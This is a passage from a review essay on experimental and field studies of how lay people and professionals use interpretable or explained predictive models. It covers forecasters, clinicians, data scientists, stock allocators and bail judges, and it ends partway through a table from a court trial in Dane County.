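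The COGAM method drops the features that are least informative about the outcome, turns nearly straight curves into bars and smooths the other curves. It repeats this with different numbers of curves and bars to produce a range of models, and the designer picks one that is accurate enough and short enough. On two of the four datasets used in simulations, some of these models were as accurate as the full additive model and as quick to read as a short linear one. On the concrete-strength data, models with simpler displays were less accurate.

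In the main experiment, 398 people each studied one of three models of Boston house prices. Participants had to pass a chart-reading test, which only about a fifth of volunteers did, so the results come from people who are unusually good with graphs.

| | Linear model, shown as bars | Hybrid | Full additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to study the charts | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Reproducing the model from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
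| Working out the effect of a change, with the charts in view | Worst | Middle | Best |

The heaviest display was the hardest to remember but the most useful while people could look at it. One likely reason it was useful is that people can read the effect of a change directly from a curve, but with a bar they have to multiply the weight by the size of the change. Negative weights also confused some participants. The three groups rated their mental effort about equally, at 5.8 out of 7 on average. Abdul and colleagues also asked how easy the display was to understand, but they report the result in two contradictory ways.

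More recent work concentrates on single curves. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) compared 57 participants' ratings of perceived load with visual properties of the plots, such as the number of peaks and dips. Such ratings may help a designer choose between two versions of a chart, but they may be a poor guide to a whole model. In the COGAM experiment, they didn't differ clearly between displays that took clearly different times to read.

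Participants in the COGAM experiment never saw a prediction that they might have to reject. More charts took longer to study and were harder to memorise, but that doesn't show that a person with many charts would overlook three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024), online participants could adjust statistical forecasts of Walmart's sales. One version of the software showed only the forecast, and another also showed the parts that add up to it: the trend level, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and special events. People who saw the parts had more to read, but their adjustments were less harmful and varied less. However, satisfaction was highest with the version that showed no parts, and some responses suggested that untrained users felt overwhelmed. People can apparently feel overloaded by a display and still do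 better with it, which is a problem for studies that measure overload by asking people about it.

### The number a person starts from

Anchoring is hard to test because a person usually has several numbers to start from. According to Feddersen's review of the literature, a forecaster's anchor may be the latest sales figure, the average of the series or her own first guess. If her forecast is close to any of them, a researcher can call it anchoring. The review also describes a 1995 experiment in which people moved too far from a statistical forecast, although it was the obvious anchor.

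A clean test of anchoring would show everyone the same model and randomly assign some participants to write down an estimate before seeing its prediction. In the apartment-price study, this order differed only between experiments, and other parts of the procedure changed at the same time. The results are consistent with anchoring but don't isolate its effect.

Anchoring is easier to rule out. If everyone commits to a forecast first and then gets the same advice, all groups start from the same two numbers. Any difference between the groups must then come from what they know or believe about the source of the advice.

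### Trusting a method too little or too much

Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues used this design in *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022). In their first experiment, which also appears in a working paper by Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), 509 online participants saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products. They forecast sales for the next period, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. They earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

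The sales figures fluctuated at random around a constant level, so the best forecast was the average of the ten periods. All participants received the same numerical advice. One group learned nothing about the algorithm. A second learned that it took the average, and saw the formula with a worked example. A third learned that the advice came from a neural network, which the researchers had trained on similar data, and saw the calculations needed to reproduce its output.

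| | No explanation | Average, explained | Neural network, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood how the algorithm derived its recommendations" (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Weight of advice | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Average error of the final forecast, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

Suppose a participant first forecast 800 units and the algorithm then advised 1,000. If she gave the advice the average weight for her group, she would have revised her forecast to 899 without an explanation, 873 if she knew the advice was an average, and 911 if she thought it came from a neural network. People relied least on the average even though they understood it best. Those who knew the advice was an average made errors 21% larger than those who knew nothing about the algorithm. Copying the advice every time would have given an average error of only 66 units.

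The loss came mostly from people who dismissed the advice. Participants kept their own forecast unchanged in 23% of decisions when they had no explanation, and in 42% when they knew that the algorithm took an average.

Lehmann and colleagues think the average disappointed people who expected something cleverer from an algorithm. Participants rated whether the method's complexity suited the task, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant appropriate. The average scored 3.0 and the neural network 4.6. Haubitz and colleagues found that each point below 4 went with a weight of advice about 0.15 lower. Ratings above 4 made no clear difference, so participants didn't seem to follow advice less when they found the method too complicated.

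These ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because participants gave them after making their forecasts. A person who had just rejected the advice may have justified that choice by calling the method too simple.

To test the explanation in another way, the researchers told everyone at the start of the second experiment that sales fluctuated randomly around a constant level, which gives people a reason to consider an average sensible. They also replaced the neural network with a method that fits a trend line and tests whether the trend is real. This time the three groups gave the advice similar weight, and errors did not differ significantly between people who knew about the average (121 units) and people who knew nothing about the method (118). Participants who found a method too simple still followed it less. The result fits the idea that people reject a simple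 rule when they don't see why the task is simple. But the researchers never varied the description of the task within one experiment, so chance or a different set of participants could have contributed to the change from the first experiment.

*Keep It Mystic?*, an earlier forecasting experiment by the same team, also found a drop in use. Explaining a simple and optimal algorithm improved people's understanding but reduced both their use of its advice and their performance. The team also ran a pilot in a class of 450 undergraduates. About 95% of the students said they would want to know how an algorithm worked, but when they had to choose which spare parts to stock, those who received an explanation followed the algorithm's advice less often.

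Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, found something similar with a different algorithm. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. After they chose a quantity, they saw a recommendation from an algorithm that adjusts its number in simple steps based on past sales. They then kept their own number or took the algorithm's.

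| What participants learned about the algorithm | Share of rounds in which they took its advice |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45% |
| Why it recommends what it does | 47% |
| How it calculates, step by step | 40% |
| Both why and how | 36% |

The drop from 45% to 40% could be due to chance (p = 0.074), but the drop to 36% is more convincing (p = 0.015). The researchers suspect "computational overconfidence", in which people who see how a calculation works think they can do better themselves. But only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the algorithm would have. Where demand was steady, though, always following the algorithm would have raised profits by only about 3%, so those who ignored it lost little.

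This is a particular problem for short models. The clinic's score has three rows, and a receptionist with ten years' experience there may well feel that three facts can't capture what she knows about patients. If she sees only a probability, she can imagine that a sophisticated method produced it. Once she has read the score, she might stop using it, even if it is the best available model. The forecasting experiments don't show that this would be a mistake if she has private information, because their participants had none.

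An explanation can also make people trust a model more than they should. In the first forecasting experiment, people gave the neural network's advice more weight when it came with an explanation they only half understood. This did no harm because the advice was excellent, but the researchers could have attached the same explanation to a badly trained network. In the fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words raised accuracy almost as much as highlighting the important ones. Perhaps any highlighting makes a verdict seem better supported, which helps as long as the verdict is usually right.

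How people react to an explanation also depends on whether they like the result. Kizilcec (*How Much Information?*, 2016) varied how much students learned about an algorithm that adjusted the grades they received from other students. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the algorithm less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. Among those given still more detail, trust was low again. The study measured trust with a questionnaire, so it doesn't show what people would do with advice. But it suggests that the amount of explanation matters most to people who already have a reason to object, such as rejected loan applicants.

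Seeing a model can therefore lead people to rely on it too little or too much, depending on whether its method impresses them. They can react either way without judging whether a particular prediction is right. In the forecasting experiments, people treated identical numbers differently because of a description that applied equally to every product.

### Following more without deciding much better

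If people follow a good model too little, anything that makes them follow it more should improve their decisions. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021; published in 2024 as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*) compared two ways of doing this. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after a speed-dating event, given the couple's ages, races, shared interests and ratings of each other. After estimating for every couple, they went through the couples again with an AI's prediction and could revise their estimates.

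Some participants saw a SHAP chart of the features that most influenced the AI overall, some saw a LIME chart for the couple in question, and others saw no explanation. Both charts are post-hoc explanations. Half of each group also learned after every couple whether the two had wanted a second date.

Outcome feedback raised weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the explanations raised it by roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Only one of the four explanation effects was statistically significant on its own, and that result depended on how the researchers treated estimates that were already close to the AI's. Combining feedback with an explanation gave no extra benefit.

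Neither feedback nor explanations changed accuracy much. Ahn and colleagues had expected larger gains because the AI was more accurate than people on average. But participants gave their own estimates some weight, and people need time to learn from feedback. Ten couples may be enough for them to learn that the AI does reasonably well, but are too few for them to learn which kinds of couple it misjudges.

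Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured accuracy directly. Their 300 online participants judged 50 people each and learned after every answer whether it was right. Half predicted who earned a high income, and half predicted which defendants would reoffend. Participants worked alone, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and a short rule. The rule named a few facts about the person that determined the AI's answer regardless of the other facts.

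For income, people did better with the AI than without it, but showing them the rule along with the prediction did not significantly improve their performance further (p = 0.28). For reoffending, the three groups did not differ significantly. The AI also had less to offer in that task, because it was right in 69% of cases and people working alone were right in 64%. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but the explanation did not significantly affect how well they could tell. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

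If the model is transparent, a misleading explanation could not be the reason for such results. A reader can also recalculate a prediction from a formula such as a points score, but not from a chart that ranks shared interests above age. So neither study can show that people would gain nothing from a complete formula.

Other results carry over more easily. Participants in both studies were lay people who saw the same facts as the AI, and in theory such people gain little from seeing a formula once they have the prediction. The comparison with feedback also carries over, because a model's record of successes and failures doesn't depend on whether people can read the model.

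In practice, feedback may be slower or incomplete. The receptionist learns within weeks who turned up, but a lender waits years to find out who repaid and never learns whether the applicants he rejected would have repaid.

### Remedies and what they cost

The apartment-price experiments seem to favour asking people for their own judgement first, since the harm didn't recur when people had priced every apartment beforehand. But the forecasters, the bread sellers and the judges of speed dates also made their own estimates first, and they still didn't use advice well. Even without an explanation, the forecasters' errors were far larger than the algorithm's. A first estimate may protect people from a bad prediction but also make them reluctant to accept a good one. These studies can't show how much of the reluctance came from the first estimate, because everyone who received advice had to make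 one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its answer. In their experiment, 199 people chose how to change meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

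People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff at a clinic that installed one might look for ways around it. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, who may not be those who most need help. The experiment didn't involve a readable formula, and its on-request design held back the AI's answer as well, which is a stronger intervention than showing the answer and hiding only the weights.

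Another approach is to make an AI's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from being right. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did little to reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, which people could solve without them, but reduced it on hard ones, where following an explanation was much quicker than finding the way alone. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

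This is one of the clearest positive results for explanations, but it again comes from an experiment with mazes, where people can check the answer. For a points score, the nearest equivalent is to make the inputs easy to check, for instance by linking "missed an appointment in the past year" to the entry in the patient's record. The receptionist could then catch a wrong entry in seconds, but the link wouldn't show whether the prediction was wrong.

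When people dismiss a simple model, the second forecasting experiment suggests that it may help to describe the task as well as the formula. For example, a clinic could tell its staff that a model with thirty features did no better than the three-row score, if that was true. The bread-shop results are less encouraging, because people who received both the reasons and the calculation used the advice least, although reasons alone did no harm.

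Altintas and colleagues also showed people the algorithm's accumulated profit next to their own. This raised trust but didn't significantly increase use of the advice, which participants took in 48% of rounds, compared with 45% for those given only general information. This comparison is less reliable than the others because most of the participants in this group joined the study months later. A running score describes the model's general quality, so it could persuade a sceptic to use a good model, but it doesn't help people recognise the next unusual case.

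Being able to change a readable model does not necessarily help people use it better. In a third version of Feddersen's software, users could adjust each part of the forecast separately, for example by raising the weekly cycle. Their adjustments varied widely and did more harm than those made in the other two versions. The model does best at estimating these parts from past sales, and a user who changes one is usually trying to improve on that estimate.

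## Studies with doctors, analysts and data scientists

In theory, professionals are most likely to benefit from a readable model. A doctor can tell whether a risk curve makes medical sense, and a data scientist can recognize carelessly prepared data. The lay people who priced apartments or forecast sales mostly had neither kind of knowledge.

### Doctors reading an additive model

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues tested whether doctors can read a transparent model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, using measurements from the first 48 hours (*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, 2020). Besides the usual curves of an additive model, it has coloured maps for some pairs of features, because the effect of one can depend on the other.

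Twelve doctors from a German university hospital took part: four with a research background, four specialists and four residents still in training. They watched a ten-minute video and then studied eight of the model's 68 charts. The researchers had chosen four charts that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. For each chart, the doctors read off the risk for a given value and found a value that matched a given risk. They then judged three to five statements, for example that 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than 30.

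| Share of correct answers | Research background | Specialists | Residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading values off the charts | 89% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Judging statements about the charts | 82% | 89% | 78% | 83% |

The doctors misjudged about one statement in six with the chart in front of them. Guessing would get about half wrong, so they clearly could read the charts. But their median rating of their own understanding was "certain", despite these errors. The doctors with a research background felt most certain, although the specialists answered more accurately. Each group had only four people, so these differences could be due to chance.

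The doctors misread values most often when a curve showed how much a measurement had varied over the 48 hours, rather than its average. They did about equally well on the statements with curves and maps, and whether or not the charts agreed with medical knowledge. They most often complained that the maps showed only faint differences and that the risk jumped up and down with small changes in a feature.

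The doctors also said whether they would keep each chart in the model. They agreed with one another about as much as if they had answered at random, scoring 0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10) on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left a lot of room for interpretation. Some doctors kept many charts and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only charts that matched their medical knowledge.

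Disagreement among doctors about which parts of a model to keep is a problem for one of the main arguments for transparent models in medicine. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that busy doctors could check such a model once and then use its predictions without checking each one. But if the doctors disagree, the approved model depends on who checked it. A group might reach a decision by discussing the charts, but the doctors in this study worked alone.

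They also reviewed only a small part of the model. A version with all 714 available features ranked patients by risk slightly better (0.872 against 0.850, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1), but it had 714 curves and more than 250,000 maps. Even in the smaller model, some charts made sense only when read together, such as the curve for a consciousness score and the curves for the separate scores that add up to it.

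The study is good evidence that the doctors can read most of such a model. It provides no evidence that reading the model improves their decisions, because they never saw a prediction for a patient.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company, who knew machine learning rather than the subject of the predictions. Each used a model that predicts from 1994 census data whether someone has a high income. Six used a transparent additive model, and the other five used an equally accurate black-box model with post-hoc SHAP charts.

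The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age, as though someone had carelessly filled in missing values. Both models then predicted a sudden peak in income at 38.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| False ages of 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
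| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| 1994 data may not suit today's incomes | 10 |
| 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The researchers had practically asked about the last two problems, which participants noticed much more often. They asked whether the model would work well on current data and, separately, for improvements based on the 20 wrong predictions. Participants noticed the other four problems, which were faults in the data itself, in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though the questions directed them to the affected features and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. The counts combine both tools, so they don't show whether the additive model made faults easier to find.

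On average, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One person who used the additive model read it correctly but didn't ask whether it was right. This participant saw the peak at 38 and couldn't explain it, but accepted it because the chart "clearly shows it".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Each saw charts from one of the two tools. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People with the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people with SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were mislabelled. However, the mislabelled charts did not clearly change how many people voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds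 rated it more ready than not.

Developers sometimes cite these studies as evidence that people can interpret additive models, as *NODE-GAM* (2021) does with both when it introduces an additive model built with neural networks. The survey showed that the additive model's charts were easier to read than SHAP's. But across both tools, only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain what the score on the charts for single features meant, and 47.6% didn't understand it at all. Many of the rest just repeated the label on the axis.

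People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. The link was encouraging but weak. Experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's confidence that the model was reasonable, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Even an expert can't find a fault that a model's chart doesn't show. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) used several algorithms to fit additive models to intensive-care data. Healthier patients often lacked a measurement related to blood oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Two of the three most accurate algorithms produced a curve with a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would make a careful reader suspicious. The third produced a smooth curve that hid the drop and underestimated the risk for patients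 with nearby values.

Many of the doctors in Hegselmann's study would also have preferred smooth curves. A designer who smooths the curves to make them easier to read may therefore remove the clue an expert needs to spot a fault. It is probably safer to look for faults in the jagged version and simplify the charts afterwards.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how professionals respond to errors in individual cases. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians thought the advice they saw came from machine-learning models, but the researchers had made it up to control the errors. The study therefore had no transparent model, and its explanations resembled post-hoc ones.

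Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with it, and four of the twelve recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations came alone, and others came with one of three explanations: a placebo that said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, or prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

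| Average score of the chosen drug | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With a placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.356 overall with it, although they would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation. Correct advice did not significantly change their score, but wrong advice lowered it to 0.299 on average (p = 0.0018). Their knowledge of the subject did not prevent bad advice from lowering their scores, and it may have made them reluctant to take good advice.

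The study's most widely applicable warning is that explanations may make bad advice more harmful, though the experiment doesn't establish that they do. Clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with facts from the patient's history. Their score of 0.262 was significantly below the score without any advice, but that gap includes the harm done by the wrong advice itself. The score was only 0.036 lower than with wrong advice alone, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 with the facts, and 0.250 to 0.345 without them).

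Knowing about machine learning didn't help either. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug in 34% of cases, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. The more familiar clinicians were more confident but slightly less accurate. Familiarity seems to have made them sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The clinicians also had little chance to learn how reliable the advice was, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model.

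Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians biased predictions with image explanations, which are also post-hoc. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on whether language models can interpret urology images, reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the AI was deliberately biased against groups such as elderly or obese patients.

### An audit of twelve patients

*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) describes a user study with 30 participants who worked in data science or were studying it. Their only task was to judge whether predictions of kidney injury for 12 hospital patients with COVID-19 were right, and half were wrong. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each of its 100 trees was small enough to read, but nobody could follow all of them at once, so the participants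 relied on post-hoc explanations.

Participants judged each patient three times. The first screen showed a chart of how much each feature had moved the prediction. The second added a chart of how the prediction would change if the most important feature had a different value, and the third added two more charts. The share of correct judgements rose from 52.2% on the first screen to 65.8% on the third.

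Some of this gain came from fewer "I don't know" answers, which the researchers counted as failures. These fell from 12.8% to 5.2% of answers. Accuracy among the remaining answers also rose, from about 60% to 69%.

The procedure also favoured the last screen, because everyone had already looked at the patient twice and might have improved without the extra charts. Baniecki and colleagues also chose the 12 patients from a set of 24, picking the ones that three experts agreed about most after seeing all the charts. The extra charts might have been less helpful for a typical patient.

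A score of 65.8% would not be good enough for a real audit. The model was right for about 90% of patients in the hospital's data. If participants were equally good at judging right and wrong predictions, then in 100 ordinary patients they would catch about 7 of the 10 errors but also reject about 26 of the 90 correct predictions. Almost four in five of their objections would be mistaken, so a hospital that overrode the model each time they objected would make worse decisions.

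### Why some people must see only the prediction

Participants in the kidney study saw an explanation from the start, so the study can compare a few charts with many, but it has no baseline without an explanation. Such a baseline matters most when a study reports a large gain.

For *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that predicts how intensive-care patients will respond to treatment, and a language model that turns post-hoc feature scores into a written rationale. With these explanations, three practising clinicians became 14.7 percentage points more accurate and decided 74% faster.

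In a separate test, the neural network was right in 75.6% of cases, while four medical students were right in 55.6%. Someone as accurate as those students could gain 20 points by copying every prediction without reading the rationale. The paper's summary of its results gives no figure for clinicians who saw only the predictions, so the 14.7 points can't be attributed to the explanations. The average also comes from only three clinicians, so one unusual person could change it a lot.

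Baniecki and colleagues describe a better design from a fraud-detection experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021). Participants worked first with the data alone, then with the model's prediction as well, and finally with an explanation too. Comparing the last two stages separates the explanation's effect from the prediction's. Jesus and colleagues concluded that the explanations they tested improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later changed the experiment's design and reached a different conclusion, so the benefit may depend on how researchers set up the task.

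Working in stages also gives people extra time with each case, as in the kidney study. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to control for this. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then after seeing the AI's dose, and then after seeing a post-hoc explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly made the explanation false by shuffling which feature went with which contribution. The false explanations came at the same stage as the real ones. If clinicians improved equally with both, the reason would have to be the extra look at the case or the mere presence of an explanation, not its content.

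| Study | Participants | What they could read | Included a stage or group with advice but no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues | 12 doctors | Transparent additive model | No, participants saw no predictions for patients |
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 and 197 data scientists | Transparent additive model or post-hoc SHAP charts | No |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Explanations of simulated advice | Yes |
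| Baniecki and colleagues | 30 data science practitioners | Post-hoc explanations of a random forest | No |

Neither study with a transparent model compared people who could read the model with people who saw only its advice, so neither shows whether reading the model improves decisions. Jacobs and colleagues included advice without an explanation, but their study had no model that participants could read. The apartment-price experiments did make this comparison, so they are still better evidence on this point, even though their participants were lay people.

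### Are experts different from lay people?

None of these studies gave experts and lay people the same task, so we can only compare them indirectly. Experts do seem to share lay people's main weakness. Data scientists accepted a peak at age 38 much as online workers accepted the apartment formula's price for extra bathrooms. Psychiatrists with bad advice did worse than those with none, as did the people pricing apartments.

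Expertise can also make people more doubtful of a model, as the older research on abandoned decision rules suggests. The clinicians most familiar with machine learning rejected nearly all the advice, although two thirds of it was right. The most experienced data scientists were the most cautious, and their caution was justified because the data contained faults. Whether an expert's doubts help therefore depends on how often the model is wrong.

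Expertise in machine learning is also a poor guide to what other professionals want from a model. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) showed 14 doctors different kinds of evidence about a neural network that predicts death from heart failure, and asked 30 machine-learning experts to guess what would raise the doctors' confidence. The experts expected doctors to respond more to learning whether the patient had survived than to changing a patient's features and watching the predicted risk change, but the doctors did the opposite. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers measured confidence, not accuracy. Still, it is a little worrying that exploring the model's behaviour seemed to raise the doctors' confidence more than finding out whether it had been right.

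## Evidence from transparent tools in real use

Most people in the experiments so far used a model in a single session and had little to lose if they misjudged it. Employees, judges and social workers may use the same tool for years, often know things about a case that the model doesn't, and have to answer for the results. Their decisions are a better guide to what happens in practice, but they are harder to interpret because organisations seldom use both a readable and a hidden version of the same model for comparison. They usually replace one tool with another or introduce a tool for the first time.

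### Stock allocation at Tapestry

Tapestry is the company behind the fashion brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Its allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out and loses sales. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied how the allocators used advice from two models.

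Brown explains in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that, for half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. Suppose the weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, and a store had sold 10, 6 and 5 handbags in those weeks, starting with the latest. The average would be 5 + 1.8 + 1 = 7.8, or about 8 handbags. An allocator can check this by hand and see that the calculation ignores next week's promotion.

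For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. The model relied on patterns in the data instead of explicit rules, so allocators couldn't easily trace how it reached a number.

Allocators accepted advice from the machine-learning model more often than advice from the average, and they made better decisions with the model's advice. DeStefano and colleagues limit this finding to situations that the allocators perceived as highly uncertain. Brown reports that when allocators overruled the readable model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money, but does not say how large these differences were.

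### Why the allocators overruled the readable model

The result surprised the researchers, who then held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two developers of the algorithms. They drew two explanations from the interviews.

DeStefano and colleagues call one of them "overconfident troubleshooting". Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. When this happened with the readable model, an allocator could examine the calculation, look for a mistake and correct it. Allocators often made up a story connecting the model's inputs to its output, and overruled the recommendation because of it. The researchers think the allocators overestimated how well they understood these complex processes.

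An allocator who expected to send 12 handbags might see a recommendation of 8, look at the three weeks of sales, and remember that it rained during two of them. She might then decide that the low figures were an accident and send 12. She may be right, but the low figures could also mean that customers are losing interest in the bag. With only three numbers to explain, she could find a similar reason to reject almost any recommendation she disliked. The formula would then have given her more reasons to override recommendations without helping her pick the right ones to override.

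The other explanation is that the allocators knew their colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. People who are unsure what to do often follow others with the same experience, and DeStefano and colleagues call the use of this tendency "social proofing the algorithm". They think the machine-learning model gained more acceptance because allocators couldn't interrogate it and knew their peers had worked on it.

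The experiment can't separate these two causes, because the model that was hard to read was also the one that colleagues had helped to build. The allocators might have accepted the three-week average just as readily if their colleagues had helped choose its weights. The interviews are useful for finding possible causes, but they came after the result and included only ten decision makers, who may not have known why they trusted one model more.

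### How alike the two models were

DeStefano and colleagues describe the models as having "a similar level of performance". According to Brown, overruling the readable model led to worse results when the two models performed similarly. In both cases, the models may still have differed in performance, and even a small difference would matter.

Suppose an order is off by 10 units on average when an allocator accepts a recommendation from either model, and by 14 when she overrules it. If allocators accept 80% of the machine-learning model's recommendations and 60% of the readable model's, their average errors are 10.8 and 11.6 units. The whole gap of 0.8 comes from the difference in how often allocators overrule the models. But if the machine-learning model is slightly better, so that its accepted recommendations are off by only 9 units, the gap doubles to 1.6, and half of it comes from the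 better recommendations rather than from how people used them.

Two models can also be equally accurate on average but make their large errors in different weeks. A three-week average doesn't account for an upcoming holiday, so an allocator who knows one is coming would be right to overrule it. She had less reason to overrule the machine-learning model, which already took holidays into account. Some of the extra overrides may therefore have been sensible, even if overruling did harm overall.

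Comparing orders where allocators overruled the readable model with orders where they accepted it is also risky. They may have overruled it mostly for products whose sales were hard to predict, and these would have done worse anyway. Comparing all decisions made with one model to all decisions made with the other avoids this problem, as long as both halves contained similar products.

Laboratory evidence makes the Tapestry result more believable. Lehmann and colleagues found that forecasters also gave less weight to a readable average, even though everyone received the same numbers. But the forecasters apparently did so because the method seemed too simple. The allocators' overconfidence is closer to what Altintas and colleagues suspected in their bread-shop experiment.

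### One model with and without an explanation

A company could test the effect of transparency by using the same model in all its offices and showing the model's workings in only some of them. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) used this design in a European public employment agency, but tested post-hoc explanations of a black-box model.

Counsellors at six job centres judged whether each newly registered person had a low, medium or high risk of being out of work for a year or more. They saw the assessment of a model with 95 features and could keep or override it. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that had contributed most to the assessment, according to SHAP. They then rated their confidence in their final decision from 1 to 5.

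The researchers used the counsellors' decisions to infer which features they treated as strong causes of unemployment. When SHAP listed these features, the counsellors became relatively more confident in the final assessment. Wan and colleagues regard this confidence as unwarranted. SHAP describes which features moved the model's output, but a counsellor can easily read it as evidence about what keeps people out of work.

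People could misread a transparent model in the same way. A receptionist who already thinks young patients are unreliable may feel vindicated when the clinic's score adds a point for being under 30. She might then be less likely to question a prediction that depends on that point, even for a student who lives next door.

The study mainly measured confidence, so it doesn't show that the explanations led to worse assessments. The researchers also assigned the explanations to whole job centres, three in each group, which makes local differences harder to rule out than if they had assigned them to individual counsellors. They argue that such differences are very unlikely to explain the result. For transparent models, the study's design is more useful than its finding, because it would work just as well for testing a points score, with the weights shown in half of the offices.

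### Bail decisions in Dane County

Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a points score with published weights, when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. It uses nine factors, mainly from the person's criminal history, and age is the only demographic one. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A separate rule combines these results with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without payment if they promise to return to court.

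In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of such a score in real court hearings, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age behind them.

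The judge also had private information from a police officer's sworn statement, which described the events that led to the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases. These percentages come from their counts:

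| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bonds among cases with a cash-bail recommendation | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail among cases with a signature-bond recommendation | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail among all cases | 25% | 26% |

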